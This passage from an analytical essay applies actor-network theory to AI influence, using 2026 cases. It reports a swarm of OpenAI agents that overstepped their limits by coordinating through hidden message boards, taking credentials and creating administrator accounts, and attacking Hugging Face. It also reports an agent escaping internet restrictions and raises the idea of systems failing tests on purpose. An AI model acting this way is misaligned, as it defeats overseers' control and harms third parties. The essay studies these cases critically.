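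The counts are rough. The investigators had too much text to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. METR had little time to check Sol's classifications, and noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Collins and Yearley's complaint about access applies twice here, because readers know many of these agents only through METR's report, and METR knew them only through Sol's reading of their transcripts.

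### How long it lasted

The attack ended within days. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

The habit of leaving messages lasted much longer. Agents at OpenAI had been exchanging notes since May, during training. On July 6 the company switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased the notes, but by July 8 other agents had built a new message board. Agents that arrived after July 13 found the new board and adopted its method of signing messages. Earlier agents had invented that method after one of them impersonated another by mistake.

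Most of these agents lasted no more than a few days, but unlike Latour and Callon's baboons, they could write. They left files, mailboxes and rules that later agents could use. But they could not have continued without OpenAI, which supplied each new generation and kept giving it the same kind of impossible task.

### Three readings of the swarm

This is much better evidence that an AI system can do the enrolling than the cases involving people. Agents defined a problem, assigned roles, held other agents to their promises and got hundreds of them to act. But the recruits were very easy to enroll. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one research model, which METR thinks may be why they understood each other's terse notes so readily, and many joined a project without much deliberation. An agent that can recruit its own copies may do far worse with a careful human, such as the maintainer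 who refused the AISI agent.

Someone who thinks companies do the enrolling can cite nearly everything that made the swarm possible. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and had unintentionally rewarded some improvised communication during training. It then launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company failed to act on several warnings. On June 27, for example, responders traced suspicious activity to agents using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

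This explains how the agents came together, but not why they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not want the attack and didn't connect it with its own agents until July 20. It had enrolled the agents to measure their skill, and they departed from that role, much as the fishermen departed from theirs.

The view that goals must come first explains the direction better. The agents were trying to pass, and many went after login details and control of infrastructure without a clear idea of how these would help, as instrumental convergence predicts. The goal also explains why new agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI erased the old one. The new agents had the same kind of instructions as the earlier ones, so the rebuilding doesn't show that a goal can survive a change of instructions.

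An agent that cared only about passing its own test, however, would not have hurt its own chances in order to help others. Some of the volunteers believed they would fail anyway, but one agreed to end its run early with a very large allowance left. Perhaps training in collaboration had given the agents another aim, or they treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR could not settle this because its investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

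### Heavy use and the cost of leaving

People and firms can also give an AI system influence without anyone recruiting them, by using it for more of their work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. In September it added that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic measured both figures itself and used its own models to rate the second.

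The consultancy McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Companies' statements about their users can be hard to interpret. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's claim that it had deployed one of its models to "hundreds of millions of people". The model was three days old, so the figure probably counts everyone who had access to it, and we can't infer the number of weekly users from it.

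None of these figures shows that anyone would be stuck without a particular model. A programmer who writes most of her code with one AI system still has ordinary files that she can open in a rival's product. The hospital group with the scheduling agent uses AI for only one job, but it would find it much harder to leave because most of its departments no longer keep their own rosters. To find an obligatory passage point, we have to look at what people can still do when a system is gone, and we had several chances to do so in 2026.

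### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that the weaknesses the method had turned up were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

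Willison (2026) happened to be running a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The model replied at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time, and at 6:59 he got an error message directing him to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. Users thus had a substitute from the same company within minutes. They also bore much of the burden of the suspension. McCann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that it affected customers everywhere, including Americans, whom the order hadn't targeted.

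Researchers signed open letters asking for the models back, and members of Congress from both parties demanded the legal justification for the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

The suspension was a weak test of dependence on the model, because hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around it in three days. GPT-4o's users had more than a year to get used to theirs. We also don't know how many of Fable 5's users accepted Opus 4.8 and how many went to a competitor. If most stayed, Anthropic's position mattered more to them than the model did.

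When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked sensitive requests. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports complaints that too many ordinary coding tasks now went to Opus 4.8 instead. A group that reran its own coding tests after the return recorded much lower scores, though nobody has independently verified them. If the complaints were right, customers who asked for Fable 5 often got a different model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can change what is in the black box while keeping the same product name.

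Access also remained scarce. Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5, then announced that from July 8 they would have to pay for it separately. After subscribers protested, it postponed the change by a few days. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who said the model would return to standard plans when "capacity allows". The government was no longer restricting access, but Anthropic apparently lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model at the old price.

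### OpenAI stops its own models

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to give up models it was using internally. By July 23 it had shut down the family of research models most involved, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and any models derived from it. Only a few of its staff had worked with the main model. OpenAI had never intended to release it, so customers lost nothing.

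OpenAI's later pauses affected more of its work. On August 18 the company announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20 an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterward that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

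The pauses most obviously set back OpenAI itself, delaying its research and a product. People waiting for the new model could keep using an existing one, from OpenAI or a competitor. OpenAI was in a race, like the company in AI 2027, but it still paused more than once, so it could do without its newest models for a few weeks. We can't tell from this whether it would accept a year-long pause, particularly if its competitors kept going.

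### A model, a company or a data center?

METR's investigation is itself a small case of dependence, with more than one possible passage point. Three people had six days to study over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). METR says they could not have done this without AI. Sol's safety filters blocked some of the work until OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

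The investigators depended most on OpenAI, which decided how much of its computing power they could use and held transcripts that no other company could have supplied. Without enough computing power, the team would have run out of time. They depended least on the particular model, since another company's model could presumably have read the transcripts.

The withdrawals also suggest that, for most users, the passage point is a company that has both a model and the means to run it. Fable 5's users got another model almost at once, and OpenAI carried on without the model it had locked away. GPT-4o's defenders lost that model because only OpenAI could run it. A data center without a good model is of little use to a hospital or a programmer, but computing power still limits what even the company can offer. A government can also cut off access entirely, as it did to Anthropic's customers in one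 evening.

To acquire this position, an AI system would have to steer the company or take control of its computers. Having millions of users isn't enough. The agents at OpenAI made some progress toward taking control of the computers. By July 19 they had administrator control over parts of the company's research infrastructure, and agents from a different model had regained access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. The next day, OpenAI's staff shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They could do so because they still controlled the machines the agents ran on.

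## Can the theory see power that has not yet been used?

An administrator account lets its holder delete files, lock out colleagues and change what other programs may do, even if the holder never does any of these things. Latour counts an actor as powerful only when others act for it, so by his definition the agents with the 22 accounts that models had created did not have power over the machines just by holding them. Most people would have said that the agents had that power until OpenAI's staff removed the accounts.

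The question matters because risk arguments are mostly about things AI systems could do but have not done. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour demands that anyone who mentions an agency say which trials produced which observable traces. He also doubted that he had a theory to apply. Latour (1999) listed "theory" among four things wrong with the name "actor-network theory", along with "actor", "network" and the hyphen. According to *Networks*, he later wrote that a network is an indicator of the quality of a text, not a thing in the world. People who use ANT to model AI influence are therefore asking more of it than he offered, and critics had found weaknesses in it long before anyone used it this way.

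### An ability that nobody has used

In a 1987 book on power, the political theorist Peter Morriss used the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of equating a power with its use. Whisky, for example, has the power to make people drunk even when it is locked in a cupboard. Turner and colleagues' POWER formula avoids this mistake, since an agent can have high POWER without ever acting.

The sociologist Steven Lukes agrees with Morriss that power is a capacity. In a 2025 preface to his book *Power: A Radical View*, published by Circus Bazaar, he writes that this capacity may exist without anyone deliberately exercising it. He also discusses political philosophers who define freedom as independence from another person's uncontrolled will. In their view, a master dominates even a servant he treats kindly, because nothing stops him from becoming cruel.

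Suppose an AI system manages the logins at a hospital and could lock out every doctor, but never has. If we extend Lukes's reasoning to it, the system already has power over the doctors. Under Latour's definition, it doesn't have that power until it locks them out, so a safety engineer who relied on this definition would recognize the power too late to prevent the lockout.

Lukes would not extend his reasoning this way. He attributes power over others to people and groups, not to machines or algorithms. He also thinks AI models lack the independent judgment needed to tell what is moral from what is merely customary. Like Timaite and Castelle's view of agency, his point is more about blame than danger.

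The philosopher Michel Foucault is closer to Latour. Ayala (2026), in *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, explains that Foucault thought power existed only in action. Foucault also separated power over people, who have some freedom to act differently, from "capacity", which people have over things. Ayala objects that this leaves machines out of politics, but the distinction is useful for testing AI systems. Engineers can use a spare computer to test whether a system can change passwords, but not whether a hospital's technicians would obey it, because that depends on the technicians.

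An actor-network theorist can use this to reply that even when nobody closes the port, the harbor master's power over the captains rests on a staffed radio room, the pilots' contracts, a clause in the insurance policies and perhaps a drill last spring. An analyst can examine all of these before the harbor master gives an order. Latour was too strict in saying that an actor who does nothing with her power is powerless, but his method of following an order along its chain also works on an order that nobody has given yet.

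People also adjust to power before anyone uses it. Lukes gives the example of censorship, which leads people to censor themselves and sometimes to believe what the censor permits. He concedes that domination may work only if the powerful use force from time to time. Both these adjustments and the occasional use of force leave traces. In the hospital group with the scheduling agent, an analyst could look for nurses who have stopped declining shifts.

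This reply doesn't cover an ability that nobody knows about. If the login system could also break into the hospital's bank account and nobody knew, nobody would have planned for it or become more cautious. A staged test might reveal the ability, but a system that recognized the test could fail it on purpose.

ANT helps more against a second mistake Morriss described, the "vehicle fallacy", which equates power with the resources someone could use to exercise it. A forecaster who judges an AI system's power by its number of copies or processors makes this mistake.

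### Traces of what has not happened

In 2020 the geographer Andrew Barry complained that ANT's insistence on observable traces made researchers skeptical of interests and forces that nobody had recorded. Writing about environmental problems, he thought it also affected which problems researchers noticed and whose voices they heard. For example, if nobody has paid to monitor a river, the people living downstream of a factory have no data to show. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* applies his complaint to AI. A chat log records what a model wrote but little about how the model arrived at it, so the visible traces may themselves keep people from noticing a problem.

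The article proposes treating present traces as evidence of what an actor may do later. It defines power-seeking as an actor's variable tendency to extend its current activities in ways that, if they happened, would give it more ability or control than it has today. Regulators already reason this way. Competition law and securities law restrict what firms might do with more power, and legislators revise the rules to address conduct that may never occur. Chatbot developers demand more data and more data centers now, and justify this by pointing to the better models they expect to build.

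This concedes much to the risk arguments, since they too infer future power from present tendencies. It also gives no rule for deciding which futures the traces support. A chatbot's growing audience could lead to a takeover, a profitable subscription business or a passing fad. To choose among these, an analyst would have to say what we should expect to observe next year under each, and the article doesn't attempt that.

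The comparison with regulators suggests how to start. An official reviewing a merger estimates whether the merged firm's customers could still go elsewhere if it raised prices, without trying to imagine everything the firm could become.

### Counting allies after the battle

The official has to make her estimate before the merger, but historians complain that Latour counts allies only after somebody has won. In *Bruno's (No History Required) Tour of the Past* (1989), the historian of science Schuster quotes Latour's rule that the winner of a dispute is whoever can muster the most well-aligned and faithful allies on the spot, and calls it tautological. The same problem arose with Renault's black boxes, which nobody could count beforehand. The word "faithful" makes the problem worse, because a follower of Latour can always explain a win by the side with fewer allies by saying that its allies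 were more faithful. According to Mladenović and Prodanović, Olga Amsterdamska made a related objection in 1990, that the theory was too descriptive and not explanatory enough.

Schuster thinks Latour conceals the problem by assuming that everyone in a dispute sees the facts and the balance of forces in the same way. Latour does allow that joining may require more of one person than of another. But one biologist may find a graph convincing while another does not, because they have different knowledge, interests and training. Historians therefore have to reconstruct what each of them knew and wanted, and the profession and society that shaped them. In Schuster's view, Latour rules this out because his theory would fail if he allowed it.

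An actor-network theorist could answer by choosing a way to measure alliances before anyone knows the outcome. Schuster notes that Latour's actors weigh what they would lose by not joining. For an existing alliance, the corresponding measure is what each ally would lose by leaving. Counting allies misses this, because a department that uses the hypothetical scheduling agent looks the same on a customer list in its first month as it does a year later, when it would lose far more by leaving.

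An observer at St Brieuc in 1974 could have made a rough estimate of this kind. A fisherman who took the protected scallops would have a catch to sell at Christmas, and he had never personally promised to leave them alone. The biologists' colleagues had much less to gain by turning against the project. The observer could have predicted that the fishermen would desert before the colleagues, though not when. She could not have predicted the empty collectors, because larvae don't decide by comparing gains and losses. Anyone who chooses this measure now already knows about the raid, so a fair test would need a case whose outcome is still unknown.

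Knowing the cost of leaving isn't enough to predict who will leave. Suppose a rival roster would save a department $5,000 a month, recovering the $60,000 cost of leaving in a year. A manager who expects to stay for five years would probably switch, while one moving to another hospital in six months might not. The cost also depends on the other allies. If all nine departments left together, they would compete for the same temporary nurses, but they could share the work of building a new roster. So the analyst has to find out what the allies want and expect of one another, which is much of what Schuster said historians had to supply.

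### Who pays for a stable network

Allies who would lose too much by leaving make a network stable, but the network may do them little good. Susan Leigh Star, an American sociologist, made this point in a 1991 essay about being allergic to onions. A fast-food chain served most customers quickly, but service became slow and awkward when she asked for a hamburger without onions, and she found it easier to scrape them off herself. She argued that a network is stable only for some people, while others work or suffer in private to keep it stable. She wanted researchers to begin by asking who benefits. In the hospital group, they might find a nurse who accepts shifts she can barely manage, although she counts as a success in the agent's monthly chart.

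Other critics think ANT misses large and lasting inequalities. Mladenović and Prodanović argue that it doesn't adequately explain why some arrangements are so much harder to reverse than others. One of their examples is modern finance, which is very hard to change because banks, multinational companies and digital technology are so closely connected. An analyst can trace those connections and still not know how to break them. Mladenović and Prodanović also want the theory to explain who gains when one network survives at the expense of others.

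*What has become of critique?*, a paper by a sociologist at Aston University, defends words such as "capitalism" and "patriarchy", which actor-network theorists refuse to use as explanations. If researchers find, across many workplaces and households, that women earn less than men and suffer more sexual violence, "patriarchy" usefully describes that pattern, even though they have not uncovered a hidden entity. *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* objects to generalized symmetry itself, arguing that we can expose exploitative global power relations only if we keep humans and non-humans distinct.

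When people talked about structures, Latour usually asked where they were. If somebody mentioned an "empire" or a "world economy", he wanted to know which building and bureau it was in, and which corridor led to it. *What has become of critique?* accepts much of this, since calling an institution powerful does little to explain how it gets its way.

Latour didn't think all places were equal, either. In a passage that Mladenović and Prodanović quote, he says that no place is bigger than any other, but that some have far safer connections to many more places. On this account, a bank's headquarters has thousands of connections that rarely fail, while a borrower may have one, which the bank can cut. Casper Bruun Jensen and a co-author, who favor ANT, object in turn that neo-Marxist critics tend to explain everything by the economy.

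These replies show that ANT can describe inequality, but they don't explain why the same people keep ending up with the safe connections. People enter each new network with different amounts of money, education and legal protection, and an analyst who starts from the first move, as Callon did, takes those differences for granted. An analyst who studied AI this way would miss the advantages a company already had. A company that owns data centers and has customers who can't easily switch could give an unremarkable system considerable influence, while a more capable system from a small firm might gain none.

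Mladenović and Prodanović suggest using ANT to study highly uncertain situations and other theories to study how the results affect an established order. That seems sensible, but *What has become of critique?* raises a difficulty with a similar concession by Latour. It is unclear how anyone would decide whether a situation has settled enough for the ordinary theories to apply.

### The mastermind in the story

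A story that follows one actor can easily make that actor seem to have planned everything. Schuster complains that Latour's innovators are always at the center of events and know almost everything. They keep asking whom to convince, how strong the resistance is, what new resources to recruit and how to change the project. Schuster says we learn nothing from this until someone describes the circumstances in which they asked, because otherwise the right answers are just the ones that led to success.

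He offers cases that don't fit this pattern. Galileo lobbied in the Vatican for the view that the Earth moves around the Sun, and failed badly. The Church condemned that view in 1616 and later put him on trial. But his books also reached younger readers he had not planned to recruit, including Descartes and Hobbes, and their support proved decisive in the long run.

The water mill is a more telling case because Latour used it himself. In *The Prince for Machines*, he writes that a mill becomes a stronghold only if a prince brings in the militia, the king's ruling and the Church's teaching to make households break their hand mills. Latour took the case from the historian Marc Bloch, but Schuster finds no prince in Bloch's account. People had known about water mills since antiquity but made little use of them while human labor was plentiful. The mills spread in medieval Europe, where labor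 was scarcer and customary rights let landowners monopolize local milling. Peasants kept using their hand mills and sometimes went to court, on and off from the eleventh century to the eighteenth. The dispute died out along with feudal rights.

Takeover scenarios share this fault to some extent, because a writer can make any plan succeed. Real agents have been less skillful. Those at OpenAI misjudged the scorer, and the one in AISI's test failed to win over the maintainer. AI 2027 has less of this fault than Karnofsky's story, because officials and executives do much of the work for Agent-4.

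Scenarios can also have effects of their own. Bareis and colleagues think the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy and locking in political choices. If they are right, people should check the scenarios carefully.

One way to check a scenario is to retell it from each ally's point of view and mark every point where that ally could leave without losing much. If a plot needs ten people to stay, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of staying, all ten will stay in only about 35 percent of cases.

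However, a system that could try the same plan three times, with different people, would have about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once. It could be bad at strategy and still succeed if its failures did it little harm and didn't make people more wary.

A technology can also become hard to avoid without anyone planning it, as the water mill did. Businesses might come to rely on AI systems because labor is expensive and their competitors are doing the same, and this reliance could be as hard to undo as if someone had planned it. But landowners collected the fees from water mills, and the influence gained through AI systems may likewise go to whoever owns them. That fits better with the view that companies do the enrolling than with the view that an AI system does.

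### What a model would have to predict

A usable model would have to predict which people, firms and machines would keep working with an AI system if it pursued a goal they had not agreed to. It would also have to estimate how much harder the system will be to remove in a year than it is today, and predict what the system will do when some of its allies leave.

An analyst can't make these predictions with ANT alone. She can use it to decide where to look, such as the radio room, the abandoned spreadsheets and the nurse who can barely manage her shifts, but not to judge how much each matters. If she also estimates what the allies want and what they would lose by leaving, she can roughly forecast who would stay and how hard the system would be to remove. She still wouldn't know how the system would respond to a department that left.

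She needs an account of the system's goals for that, but she can't observe them directly, so her predictions have to be conditional. If the scheduling agent's goal is to keep as many departments as possible, it will look for ways to win surgery back. If its goal is only to fill shifts, it should let surgery go once surgery can fill its own. Combining the two accounts gives her predictions specific enough to turn out wrong, though she still can't know beforehand which goal the agent has. To test them, the hospital group would have to write them down before letting surgery leave.
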